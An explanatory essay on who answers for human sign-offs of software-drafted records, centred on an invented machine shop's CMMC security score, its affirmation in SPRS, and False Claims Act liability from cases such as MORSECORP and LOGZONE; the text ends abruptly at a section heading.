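# Who answers for organisational sign-offs on software-drafted records, and how interfaces can keep the sign-off a human act

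## What a sign-off asserts, and what changes when software drafts the record

In an organisational sign-off, a person declares on behalf of an organisation that a document is true. Companies sign off accounts for regulators, manufacturers sign off test results for customers, and police officers sign off reports that courts will read. The more exact term for this act is affirmation, and the person who does it is the signatory. The signatory affirms a record, which is a document or data entry that others will rely on as an account of what is or was the case.

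People used to write nearly all such records, so a signatory with doubts could ask the author. Software now drafts many of them, though a person still signs. A language model, a program that generates text from patterns in the text it learned from, can turn notes into a finished report, and compliance products can inspect a company's computers and write up the results. In *HAIF*, a proposed and so far untested method for running teams of people and AI systems, Bara (2026) writes that a program can produce a 20-page report in seconds, while a person needs hours to validate it.

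### Five steps from draft to reliance

Pellworth Machining, an invented machine shop with 40 employees and one IT manager, makes parts for a larger defence supplier and holds technical drawings that the US government wants protected. Under CMMC (Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification), the defence department's programme for assessing contractors' security, Pellworth has to keep a written security plan and report a score. It buys software that drafts the plan and computes a score of 104 out of 110, and the company's president signs.

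| Step | What happens | Who or what can do it | At Pellworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Text and data entries take shape | A person, a program, or both | The product writes the plan from computer settings and the IT manager's answers |
| Checking | Someone or something compares the draft with the facts | A person inside the organisation, a program, or an outside examiner | The product tests the settings it can reach; the IT manager reads the rest |
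| Scoring | A formula turns the results into a number or a status label | A program, or a person with a worksheet | The product computes 104 out of 110 |
| Affirming | Someone declares the record true for the organisation | A person with authority to speak for it | The president signs |
| Reliance | Others act on the record | Officials, customers, courts, and sometimes their software | The defence department and the larger supplier trust Pellworth with the drawings |

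A number or label that software computes about a record or an organisation, such as Pellworth's 104, is a generated score.

The table separates the steps more neatly than most products do. Often one program drafts, checks and scores in a single pass, from the same data. Suppose Pellworth's plan states that every remote login requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The product took this from a setting in the firm's email system and never reached an old file server that staff use from home, which doesn't require the second proof. The check matches the draft because both rely on the same setting, so the score counts the requirement as met. The IT manager or the president might catch the mistake, but an official who sees only the score cannot.

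### How an output becomes someone's claim

The sentence about remote logins is clear and specific while it is still in the draft, but nobody has yet claimed that it is true. Philosophers of language distinguish the content of a sentence from what a speaker does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example of someone who says that there will be umbrella salesmen in the street if it is raining. The speaker utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is.

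On one family of theories, a content becomes an assertion when someone commits to it. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, traces the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whose model was the sworn affidavit. A person who swears one goes before a notary or magistrate and deliberately arranges for "evil consequences" to follow if the statement is untrue. Peirce thought everyday assertion works the same way with smaller stakes, since a speaker who turns out to be wrong loses some reputation for truthfulness.

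Shapiro thinks liability alone doesn't fully explain assertion. Someone who declares "I'll eat my hat if Smith isn't guilty" accepts a penalty if wrong, but it isn't obvious that they owe evidence of Smith's guilt to a listener who asks for it. Shapiro therefore prefers the philosopher Robert Brandom's version, in which a person who asserts something takes on a duty to meet appropriate challenges, by giving grounds, defusing the challenge or retracting, and also permits listeners to base their own claims on the assertion.

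Both versions fit the sign-off, and the difference between them matters. Pellworth's president can take on liability just by signing, but she can answer "How do you know?" only if she, or someone she has consulted, has checked. A signatory who accepts the penalty but has no grounds to offer is like the man with the hat.

Some philosophers take seriously the possibility that the program itself is making the claim. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the case on both sides. In favour, developers tune chatbots to give true and informative answers, and a chatbot will often defend an answer, explain it, or withdraw it under pressure, much as a human speaker would. The objection closest to sign-offs comes from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who hold that only something open to sanction can assert. This requires that others keep track of its credibility, that it is sensitive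 to this tracking, and that losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings, which recalibrates itself after enough presses. It responds to complaints but has no interests that a bad reputation could damage, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots differ in this respect. Williams and Bayne settle on a middle category, "proto-assertion", which they derive from the way the capacity to assert develops.

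An organisation can leave that dispute open. Williams and Bayne also discuss Philip Nickel's proposal that ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, or else with nobody. Nickel compares such speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour, where she does the talking but the request is her father's. Williams and Bayne object that such cases have an obvious principal, the person whose speech act it really is, while an ordinary exchange with a chatbot often has none. For records, affirmation answers this objection by supplying the principal. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, likewise allows that machine outputs may work as proxy assertions once human principals have authorised or adopted them. When Pellworth's president signs, she adopts the sentence about remote logins on the firm's behalf, and it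 becomes the firm's claim.

Adopting the sentence doesn't make it any better supported. Jülich, writing about AI systems that answer questions of public consequence, separates responsibility from grounds. A checkable certificate gives people something to contest but makes no one responsible, and accepting responsibility does not produce grounds. He also separates a system's entitlement to make claims about its own computations from its entitlement to make claims about the world. This second distinction applies directly to Pellworth. The product may be able to prove that it applied the scoring formula without error even though the file server still accepts a bare password.

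### Three kinds of attestation, and a fourth use of the word

An attestation is a formal statement vouching for a record. Readers of a document need to know who is vouching, but they can't tell from the word alone.

An organisation may attest to its own condition, as Pellworth does with its plan and score. It has the best access to the facts but also an interest in how they look. An independent examiner may instead give an opinion after testing evidence. A common example is the SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant commits to a professional judgement about a service company's controls over the data it handles. In a personal certification, individuals state in their own names what they have reviewed, know or have done. Pellworth's president affirms on the firm's behalf, so the governing law determines whether she faces personal consequences if the affirmation is false.

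The annual report of a large American listed company contains all three. Management reports on the company's controls over its financial reporting, under the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*. An outside auditor gives an opinion on those controls. The chief executive and the chief financial officer each add their own certification.

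Attestation has a separate meaning in computer security, where it is a machine's signed proof of its own state. For instance, a chip in a server computes a fingerprint of the software the server has loaded and signs it with a secret key, so that another machine can verify what is running. No person vouches for anything at that moment. Related tools let software companies prove how they built a program. Farrag and Saber (2026) note in *Where Accountability Lives* that three well-known ones establish that a step ran and that a named identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change.

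Farrag and Saber examined product documentation for four AI coding tools, along with the controls and contract terms that govern their output. They point out that an approval of a code change records an action by a party with the authority to take it, but not what that party understood. The approving party need not be human. The documentation for the coding tool Cursor describes a product that evaluates proposed code and records the result as an approval, while Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for the evaluation. Documents of this kind show "signed", "verified" and "approved" on screen in the same typeface whether a person or a program did the work.

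### Why laws ask for a named person

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, shows what legislators want a signature to assert. Section 302 of the Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, directs the SEC to require the principal executive and financial officers of listed companies to certify every quarterly and annual report. Each officer states that he or she has reviewed the report and that, based on the officer's knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing whose absence would make it misleading. Each also states that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition.

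The rest of the certification limits how far officers can use the phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" to excuse errors they missed by not reading the report. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) also required officers to certify that they were responsible for the company's disclosure controls, that they had designed those controls so that material information would reach them, and that they had evaluated how well the controls worked within 90 days before filing. An officer who had arranged not to receive that information would therefore be making a false statement about the controls.

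The SEC fixed the certification's wording and forbade officers to change it, even in ways that seem inconsequential. The current rule, *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), also bars an officer from having someone else sign under a power of attorney. Staff and software may prepare everything before the signature.

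The SEC justified the new rule by saying that investor confidence had suffered, partly because people believed that corporate officers "may not devote sufficient attention" to preparing their companies' reports. Officers were already answerable as signatories, and the SEC stated that the rule added a legal obligation without changing the standard of liability. The rule was meant to make officers pay more attention. The SEC described the burden of certifying as "reading and thinking critically about" each report, and estimated for a paperwork budget that this would add five hours of work to a foreign company's annual report. It predicted that officers would take more care, but had no measurement of how they read.

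Congress did add criminal penalties in another section of the Act, which requires a separate written certification. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short of the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. For wilful certification, the limits rise to $5 million and twenty years. This certification clearly resembles Peirce's affidavit, with the consequences set out in advance.

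### Accountability and the responsibility gap

A name tells outsiders whom to question. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information alone does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it and nothing has to happen as a result.

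A responsibility gap exists when no person meets the usual conditions for bearing responsibility for what a machine does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create one, because their makers and operators cannot in principle predict what the machines will do and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, however, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily lead to a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

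Where a law or a contract requires a signature, a gap in responsibility is unlikely, because somebody always has to answer for the record. The more pressing worry for sign-offs is the mismatch between the responsibility people carry and the control they have, which *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes. At worst, the signatory becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. How close Pellworth's president comes to this depends partly on what she can find out before signing. She cannot inspect the product's code or foresee its errors, but she can ask the IT manager which machines the product never reached.

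## How a defence contractor affirms a security score

CMMC links a computed score to a named person's affirmation more openly than most sign-off schemes do. The programme protects controlled unclassified information, which is material, such as technical drawings, that is not secret but that the government wants to keep from outsiders. Contractors who hold it must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* lists 14 families of requirements, including access control and incident response.

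For years the Department of Defense relied mostly on contractors' own statements that they met the standard. It announced the CMMC programme in 2019 to move away from this "self-attestation", according to its final rule (Department of Defense, 2024). By the time it published the rule, its own assessors had examined 357 entities. It expected 8,350 medium and large entities to need an assessment by an outside firm under the new programme.

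The rule is part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). Level 1 covers less sensitive contract information and has 15 requirements. Level 2 has all 110, and Level 3 adds 24, which government assessors check. Pellworth holds protected drawings, so it needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment. It can't rely on the status of the larger supplier it works for, because each subcontractor has to assess and affirm its own systems.

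Each firm also needs an affirming official. Under the rule, this is a senior representative from within the organisation who is responsible for its compliance and has the authority to affirm it. Neither an outside consultant nor the company that sells the compliance software can fill the role. At Pellworth, the affirming official is the president.

### The plan and the evidence

Pellworth first decides which machines are in scope. These include any machine that processes, stores or transmits the drawings, and any equipment that protects those machines. The firm may exclude a computer that cannot handle the drawings and does not protect any machine that does, but it has to be ready to justify excluding it. Pellworth's old file server stores drawings, so all 110 requirements apply to it.

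The firm then writes its system security plan, which describes each system in scope and how the firm meets each requirement. Without an up-to-date plan, nobody can complete the assessment, so the firm gets no score.

In the assessment, each requirement breaks down into several objectives, and the firm meets the requirement only if its evidence satisfies every objective that applies. The evidence must be in final form, so working papers, drafts and unapproved policies do not count. A password policy written by a language model, however good, therefore does not count as evidence unless a manager approves it.

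The wording of the plan can also change the result. A requirement counts as met if it does not apply to the firm, if the plan describes a lasting exception to it, or if the firm has a temporary deficiency that it is reviewing and making progress on fixing.

Pellworth's computer-controlled milling machines are operational technology, which the rule classes among "specialized assets" because firms cannot fully secure it. Pellworth has to list the machines, show them on its network diagram, and describe in the plan how it manages their risks. A Level 2 assessor reviews the plan but does not test the machines against the other requirements. If a program wrote that part of the plan, the assessor is mostly reviewing the program's text.

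### From gaps to a number

The Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Scoring Methodology* starts every Level 2 firm at 110 points and subtracts points for each unmet requirement, based on how much damage the gap could do.

| Points lost | What the gap could lead to | Requirements | Most a firm can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of protected information | 44 | 220 |
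| 3 | A specific and confined effect on security | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | A limited or indirect effect on security | 51 | 51 |
| No deduction | The security plan itself, without which there is no score | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 110 | 313 |

A firm that has a plan but meets nothing else therefore scores 110 − 313 = −203, the bottom of the range.

A firm can earn partial credit on two of the 44 most heavily weighted requirements. One is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A firm that has it only for remote and privileged users (those with special powers over a system) loses three points instead of five. The other is encryption. A firm loses three points if it encrypts protected information with a product that lacks the required federal validation, and five if it doesn't encrypt the information at all. On every other requirement, a firm that almost complies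 loses as many points as one that does nothing.

Requirements carry different weights in the score, so a firm could meet 88 of the 110 and still score zero if the 22 it missed were among the heaviest. People who see "88 out of 110" may well mistake it for the number of requirements met.

### Two firms with 88 points

Before Pellworth bought its compliance product, its IT manager assessed the firm by hand and found eight gaps. Two were worth five points each, three were worth three each and three were worth one each, so the score was 110 − 22 = 88. Tarn Valley Castings, another invented firm, has twenty-two gaps worth one point each and also scores 88.

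Neither has met everything, so neither can have final status. A firm with gaps may still get conditional status, which lets it win contracts while it fixes them, if it lists the gaps in a "plan of action and milestones" and satisfies the rule on which gaps it may defer. The rule has three parts:

- The score divided by 110 must be at least 0.8. Since 0.8 × 110 = 88, both firms pass with nothing to spare.
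- No deferred gap may cost more than one point. The only exception is encryption that is in use but lacks federal validation, which costs three.
- Some requirements can never wait, whatever they cost. These are the security plan and five one-point items: connections to outside systems, control of publicly posted information, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and management of physical access devices such as keys.

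| | Pellworth, scored by hand | Tarn Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point gaps | 2 | 0 |
| Three-point gaps | 3 | 0 |
| One-point gaps | 3 | 22 |
| Requirements met | 102 | 88 |
| Score | 88 | 88 |
| Reaches the 0.8 threshold | Yes | Yes |
| May defer all its gaps | No | Yes, if none is on the list of items that can never wait |
| Status | None | Conditional |

Pellworth meets 14 more requirements than Tarn Valley but gets no status. Even if one of its three-point gaps is the encryption exception, it has to close the other four heavy gaps before it can qualify. If it closes all five, its score rises to 107, and it can defer the remaining three gaps as long as none is on the forbidden list. Tarn Valley would also have no status, even with its score of 88, if one of its twenty-two gaps were a missing log of who enters the building.

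A higher score doesn't show whether a firm can defer its remaining gaps. A firm at 105 might have five small gaps that it can defer or one large gap that it can't.

Pellworth's later score of 104 shows how a software error of a few points can decide whether the firm has any status. Suppose the product lists the six missing points as six one-point items, all of which the firm may defer. On those figures, Pellworth qualifies for conditional status. But the product has counted multi-factor authentication as met, and the old file server still accepts a bare password from staff at home. Partial credit is for firms that cover their remote users, and Pellworth has missed some of them, so a strict assessor would probably take off five points and a lenient one three. The true score is then 99 or 101. Both are far above 88, but Pellworth has no status with either, because it cannot defer a gap worth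 more than one point.

### What goes into SPRS

The firm enters its result in SPRS (the Supplier Performance Risk System), the defence department's database of contractors' scores and affirmations. For a Level 2 self-assessment, the rule requires at least the level, the date, the scope, the codes that identify the company, the overall score, and whether the firm is deferring fixes for any gaps and complies with the rule on doing so. It does not require a result for each requirement. An outside firm that does the assessment must submit much more, including the assessors' names, a finding for every objective, and a list of the evidence files with a digital fingerprint of each. A self-assessed firm must keep its evidence itself for six years.

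So a contracting officer who looks up a self-assessed firm may see a score and a status without seeing what produced them. The score alone would not distinguish Pellworth from Tarn Valley, and the status would do so only if whoever prepared the entry judged each gap correctly.

The affirming official then completes the entry. SPRS's *Affirming Official (AO) for CMMC Tutorial* explains the screens, starting from the email or informal notification that an assessment is waiting. At Pellworth, the president logs in with an account that has the right permissions and finds the record marked "Pending Affirmation". She can correct the data at this point. The system fills in her own details from her registration, and she cannot change them on that screen. A window then shows her the information to review, with expandable assessment details. If something is wrong, she cancels and goes back. Otherwise,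 she ticks a box to certify the statement and clicks "Affirm", and the record then shows the firm's status.

The tutorial has no step in which the official opens the security plan or speaks to whoever did the assessment. A careful official will have done both beforehand, but an official can complete the same screens without doing either.

### What the official declares

The rule requires the affirmation to include the official's name, title and contact details. The official must also attest that, for every system in scope, the organisation has implemented and will maintain all the security requirements that apply to its status.

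The text on the SPRS screen is somewhat different. *What the SPRS CMMC Affirmation Says*, a 2025 guide from the testing and compliance company Smithers, reproduces it. By submitting, the named official indicates that he or she "has reviewed and approved of the submission" and attests that the systems in scope comply with the CMMC requirements in part 170. The text then warns that misrepresentation may lead to criminal prosecution, civil liability under the False Claims Act (the US law against knowingly submitting false claims to the government) and contractual remedies.

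An official makes two statements here, one about the firm and one about their own review, and either can be false while the other is true. Pellworth's president might read everything with care and still be wrong about the file server. If she clicks through without reading, her statement about her review is false even if the systems comply perfectly. Only she can make that statement true, because neither the IT manager nor the product can do her reviewing for her.

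The SPRS text also lacks the qualification "based on the officer's knowledge", which appears in the certification that Sarbanes-Oxley requires of company officers. This alone doesn't settle how the law treats an honest mistake. Company officers must also state that they designed controls to bring important information to them. The SPRS text has no equivalent statement, so an affirming official doesn't have to say how she would have found out about a forgotten server.

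Tarn Valley's official can truthfully attest to compliance while twenty-two requirements are unmet. Her statement is most naturally read as affirming compliance with the whole of part 170, which lets a firm defer certain gaps for a time. On that reading, it is true only if the rule lets the firm defer all twenty-two. She needs to know which requirements are unmet, and the score of 88 doesn't identify them.

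### Affirming again each year

A firm has to repeat its Level 2 self-assessment every three years, but its official has to affirm when the firm reaches conditional status, when it reaches final status, and every year after that.

Suppose Tarn Valley gets conditional status in early March 2026. It has 180 days to close its gaps and carry out a second assessment limited to them. If it misses the deadline, the status expires and it can't win new contracts that require that status. If it finishes in August 2026, its official affirms a second time, and again in August 2027 and August 2028, before a full reassessment falls due by March 2029. The first two of these four affirmations follow an assessment, but the last two come in years when the rule requires no new one.

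In that time, staff may leave, and the firm may replace machines or add a server. The acquisition rule that brought CMMC into contracts (Department of Defense, 2025) ties the word "current" to no changes in compliance, and clarifies what the word means for both a status and an affirmation. An official who affirms in the second year therefore needs a way to learn what has changed since the first, which the year-old score doesn't show.

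If the affirming official does nothing, the assessment lapses. SPRS makes the "Affirm" button available 60 days before each annual deadline, and she could easily click it again without rechecking the score.

### Where software comes in

Software is well suited to drafting the plan, since the document is long and much of it follows a pattern. PreVeil's *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* describes the company's own "AI-enabled compliance documentation software", which it says more than 2,000 small and medium-sized businesses use, at $3,500 per company per year. A small firm with one IT manager has good reason to want such a product. But the plan also sets which machines are in scope and which exceptions apply, so any draft of it is also a proposal about the score. Pellworth's IT manager should check those passages first.

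Software collects evidence well when it can read a setting on a machine. It can check every day whether a computer locks after a period of inactivity, which helps with the problem of the second year. It has more trouble with physical requirements. It may find a policy on escorting visitors, but it can't check whether anybody walks with them through the workshop. Three of the requirements that can never be deferred, on escorts, access logs and devices such as keys, are physical.

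Computing the score is the safest step to hand over to software. Once somebody has marked each requirement as met or unmet, the program only has to subtract points for the unmet ones, with two special cases for partial credit. It will do this more reliably than a tired person working by hand. The error in Pellworth's score of 104 came earlier, in the finding about remote logins.

A product may also "pre-validate" the affirmation by checking the entry before the official sees it. Some of these checks would be useful. A program can confirm that the score matches the list of gaps, that it reaches 88, that no deferred gap is too heavily weighted or on the forbidden list, and that the plan is recent. Such a check would have stopped Pellworth if it had tried to claim conditional status with its hand-scored 88. The 104 would have passed, though, because every test would have used the incorrect finding.

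The word "pre-validated" is also a risk because it suggests that the official has only a formality left to complete. The software has tested whether the entry is consistent, but she is about to declare that it is true. A more accurate label would list the checks the program ran and the machines it never reached.

### The position in December 2026

The department had planned to introduce outside assessment in stages. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, Phase 2 would have made a Level 2 assessment by an accredited outside firm a condition of winning many contracts.

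On 13 July 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase 2. According to its *About CMMC*, the programme is paused in Phase 1 and may require only self-assessments, at Levels 1 and 2. The department will also carry out selected assessments of its own. The suspension did not change the 110 requirements, the three-year cycle, the annual affirmation or contractors' duty to protect the information.

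In Air University's *War Department changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification requirements*, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave the reasons as "prohibitive compliance costs" and excessive bureaucracy, especially for small businesses. The department had announced CMMC seven years earlier as a way to move away from self-attestation. It now set up a task force to review the whole programme in 60 days and asked industry for comments. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, reported that the request sought views on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", among other subjects.

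The task force drew its members from across the department, including its acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, and from the Small Business Administration and the White House. Davies declined to name them but committed to publishing their report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). By 9 September the department had received more than 1,100 responses totalling over 10,000 pages, and more than half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is weak evidence that the pause is wise, because the respondents were contractors affected by the requirements. Davies also said that the framework should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single point in time. The annual affirmation does have that weakness, but even if software checked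 more often, someone would still need to look at what it cannot reach.

By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the department has adopted any of them, and its programme page still describes the July arrangement.

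For Pellworth, the pause removes a check that might have found the file server. The rule would still have required the president's affirmation after an outside assessment, but she could have relied on the assessor's findings. Now she has only the IT manager's work and the product's. The department can still send its own assessors, and their findings override any status a firm has claimed. The law firm Jenner & Block warns in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* that liability for inaccurate SPRS entries continues, and that the risk may have grown now that self-assessment is the main form of verification.

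## Who is liable when an affirmed record is false

If Pellworth's president affirms a score that turns out to be wrong, the main legal danger is the False Claims Act. A wrong score alone doesn't break that law. The government must also prove that someone sought public money with a false claim or record, that the falsehood was material, meaning it could have affected payment, and that whoever was responsible acted knowingly.

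### Claims, records and materiality

*United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), filed in a suit against the Georgia Institute of Technology over its security score, quotes the Act's main provisions. Under the Act, a claim is a request for money made to the government or to a contractor that spends government money on the government's behalf. Pellworth's invoices to the larger supplier can therefore count as claims, even though Pellworth never bills the defence department.

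The invoice is the claim, and the score in SPRS is a record that supports it. One provision covers anyone who knowingly presents a false claim, and another covers anyone who knowingly makes or uses a false record material to one. Both also cover anyone who knowingly causes someone else to do so. The president could therefore break the law by knowingly affirming a false score, even if a clerk sends every invoice.

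A score can be false even when every finding behind it is correct. The complaint alleges that Georgia Tech posted a score for a "campus-wide" computer system that did not exist, while the laboratory that held protected information had never calculated a score of its own. It also alleges that a senior manager at the university had warned that the government would take the number for an overall score. Pellworth could make a similar mistake by leaving the old file server out of scope, even if it scored everything else accurately.

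The Act defines "material" as "having a natural tendency to influence, or be capable of influencing," payment. Under that test, the size of an error matters less than what depends on it. Pellworth's error of three or five points determines whether the firm has any status at all. If the product had instead missed a one-point gap that Pellworth was free to defer, the true score would be 103 and the firm would have conditional status either way. Its lawyers could then argue much more plausibly that the error made no difference.

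A defendant who loses pays three times the government's damages plus a civil penalty, which ranged from $13,946 to $27,894 when the department filed its complaint. The government does not have to prove specific intent to defraud.

### What counts as knowing

The Act treats actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard alike. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what the three have in common. Whistleblowers had accused two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, of overcharging Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. These programmes often capped what they paid for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The chains ran discount schemes for years but reported their higher retail prices. The whistleblowers had evidence that the companies believed they should report the discounted prices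 and tried to hide them from regulators.

A federal appeals court ruled for the chains anyway, on the ground that a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" in a way that made their claims accurate. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. It held that the Act is concerned with what the defendant knew and believed when submitting the claim, and it sent the cases back to the lower courts. The official summary of the ruling explains the three terms as follows:

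- **Actual knowledge** refers to what the defendant is aware of.
- **Deliberate ignorance** means that the defendant is aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoids finding out.
- **Reckless disregard** means that the defendant is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submits it anyway.

A contractor's president who doubts that her firm meets a requirement cannot defend her affirmation by having a lawyer find a generous reading of the rule a year later. But if she honestly misunderstood the requirement, the government can't prove knowledge just by showing that a better-informed person would have understood it correctly.

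The chains also argued that they had at most misstated the law, and that this was not fraud. The Court replied that their statement about their own prices implied facts. The same reasoning probably applies to an official who attests that her systems comply with the CMMC rule. She is applying a legal standard, but she is also making a factual claim to the government about how her staff log in.

### Two inflated scores

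MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, settled a False Claims Act case in March 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* and *Settlement Agreement* with MORSECORP, 2025). LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company that worked for the Navy, settled in June 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* and *Settlement Agreement* with LOGZONE, 2026).

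| | MORSECORP | LOGZONE |
|---|---|---|
| Score in SPRS | 104 (January 2021) | 110 (October 2021) |
| Later finding | −142 (July 2022) | −170 (February 2024) |
| Who found it | A consultant the company hired | Defence department assessors |
| Payment, before interest | $4.6 million | $507,144 |
| Part of the payment that is restitution | $2.3 million | $253,572 |
| Who pays | The company | The company |

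MORSECORP's consultant found that the company had fully implemented only about 22% of the controls, and proposed 72 plans for fixing the rest. Of these, 28 involved only documents, 13 involved only technical work, and 31 involved both. Good drafting software might have helped with the documents, but 44 of the plans required technical work.

The company left its score at 104 for more than ten months after hearing from the consultant. It posted a new score of 57 in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, and reached 110 in May 2024. Crowell & Moring's law-firm note *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the company's settlement as the first under the False Claims Act based on a defence contractor's failure to update its score after a third party gave it a lower one.

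In both cases the government's allegations covered claims for payment made before the company posted its score. MORSECORP's claims went back to January 2018, three years before it posted its score, and LOGZONE's to May 2021, five months before. The government's underlying complaint was that each company kept claiming payment while knowing it fell short of the security requirements. The inflated score made that complaint easier to support.

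Neither company admitted liability. The department described its claims against LOGZONE as allegations only, and DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reports that the settlement includes no admission. MORSECORP "admitted, acknowledged and accepted responsibility for" a list of facts that included both scores, the dates and the missing controls, but not knowingly submitting a false claim.

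The companies paid, and no official did. Each paid exactly twice the restitution, less than the triple damages the Act allows. LOGZONE paid about three-quarters of the $682,193 it had received under the two Navy contracts. Neither company may charge the settlement, or the cost of investigating and defending the case, to its government contracts.

The agreements do not protect the officials, however, because both leave open "any liability of individuals" and any criminal liability. The whistleblower at MORSECORP was its head of security, and he had sued the chief executive as well as the company, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. He received $851,000 of the settlement and gave up his claims against the company's officers, but the government kept its own.

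LOGZONE's case began with a government audit and involved no whistleblower, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*. That could become important, because three Supreme Court justices have questioned whether the Constitution lets private people sue on the government's behalf, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). Most district courts have rejected the challenge, but one federal judge in Florida did not. If the challenge succeeds, the government will have to find more of these cases itself, at a time when it has paused outside assessments.

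LOGZONE settled, so no court ruled on materiality. At trial, the company might have argued that the score can't have mattered much to the Navy, which paid its invoices up to March 2025, thirteen months after the government's own assessors had arrived at −170. The government could have answered that the assessors and the people who approved the invoices worked in different places, and that under the Act a falsehood need only be capable of influencing payment to be material.

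The settlements also offer limited guidance on an affirming official's liability. Both companies posted their scores before CMMC's affirmation requirement took effect, and neither agreement states who calculated the score or whether software did.

### Three ways to affirm the same false score

Suppose Pellworth's president affirms the score of 104 while the old file server still accepts a password alone. The record is false, and the error is material because it gives the firm a status it should not have. Whether she and the firm are liable then depends on knowledge.

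If she clicks "Affirm" without reading anything, she has no actual knowledge of the server. Whether she was reckless depends on what else she knew. If she remembered that the IT manager had scored the firm at 88 by hand, and wondered how the product had reached 104 when nobody seemed to have fixed much, the government would say she was conscious of a serious risk. If she sincerely believed that the software tested every machine, her lawyers would call it an honest mistake, and they would have a reasonable case under the Supreme Court's definitions. It is less clear whether she would be reckless if she missed a risk so obvious that she should have noticed it.

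Not reading the submission causes her another problem, because she also declares in SPRS that she has reviewed it, and she knows that she hasn't. The government would still need to show that this false statement, considered separately from the one about the server, could have influenced payment. It could argue that it asks for a senior person's review because it relies on one. Her lawyers would answer that the government pays for secure systems, regardless of who reads the paperwork. There is no known ruling on this question.

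Suppose that before she affirms, the IT manager emails her to say that staff at home can still reach the old server with only a password, and she does nothing. This is the government's easiest case, and it resembles both MORSECORP's silence after its consultant's report and the warning that Georgia Tech allegedly ignored. She would have a defence if she had investigated and honestly concluded that the IT manager was mistaken. If the email arrived a month after she affirmed, it would not make the original affirmation knowingly false, because that depends on what she believed at the time. But the firm would send every later invoice with the warning on file, and she would have to affirm again within the year.

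A more careful president might pick 15 of the 110 requirements at random, ask the IT manager to show her the evidence for each, and keep a dated note of what she saw. If multi-factor authentication is not among the 15, the record she affirms is still false, but she has grounds for believing it, and the note helps her prove that. But if three of the 15 had failed and she had affirmed anyway, the note would be good evidence that she knew the rest might be wrong too.

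Her sample protects her more than it corrects the record. If the software has got one of the 110 requirements wrong, a random sample of 15 will miss the error about 86% of the time. Sampling works much better when many entries are false. On the consultant's figures, MORSECORP had only about 24 of its 110 controls fully in place, so a random sample of five would almost certainly have found a gap.

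Even if the president was honest, Pellworth may owe money. In both settlements, the government also gave up claims for breach of contract, payment by mistake and unjust enrichment, which do not require proof that anyone lied. It also alleged negligent misrepresentation, which concerns carelessness, against Georgia Tech. The president's innocence may not protect the company under the False Claims Act either, because a company acts through its staff and the IT manager may have known what she did not.

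We know of no decided False Claims Act case about an AI-drafted affirmation, although one may exist. In *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*, Robles (2026) reports on a related dispute in which an appeals board found that a contractor might have used AI to falsify financial documents. That would be deliberate fabrication. Courts have said little about the more ordinary problem of an official who trusts an inaccurate draft.

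### A brief that passed between two law firms

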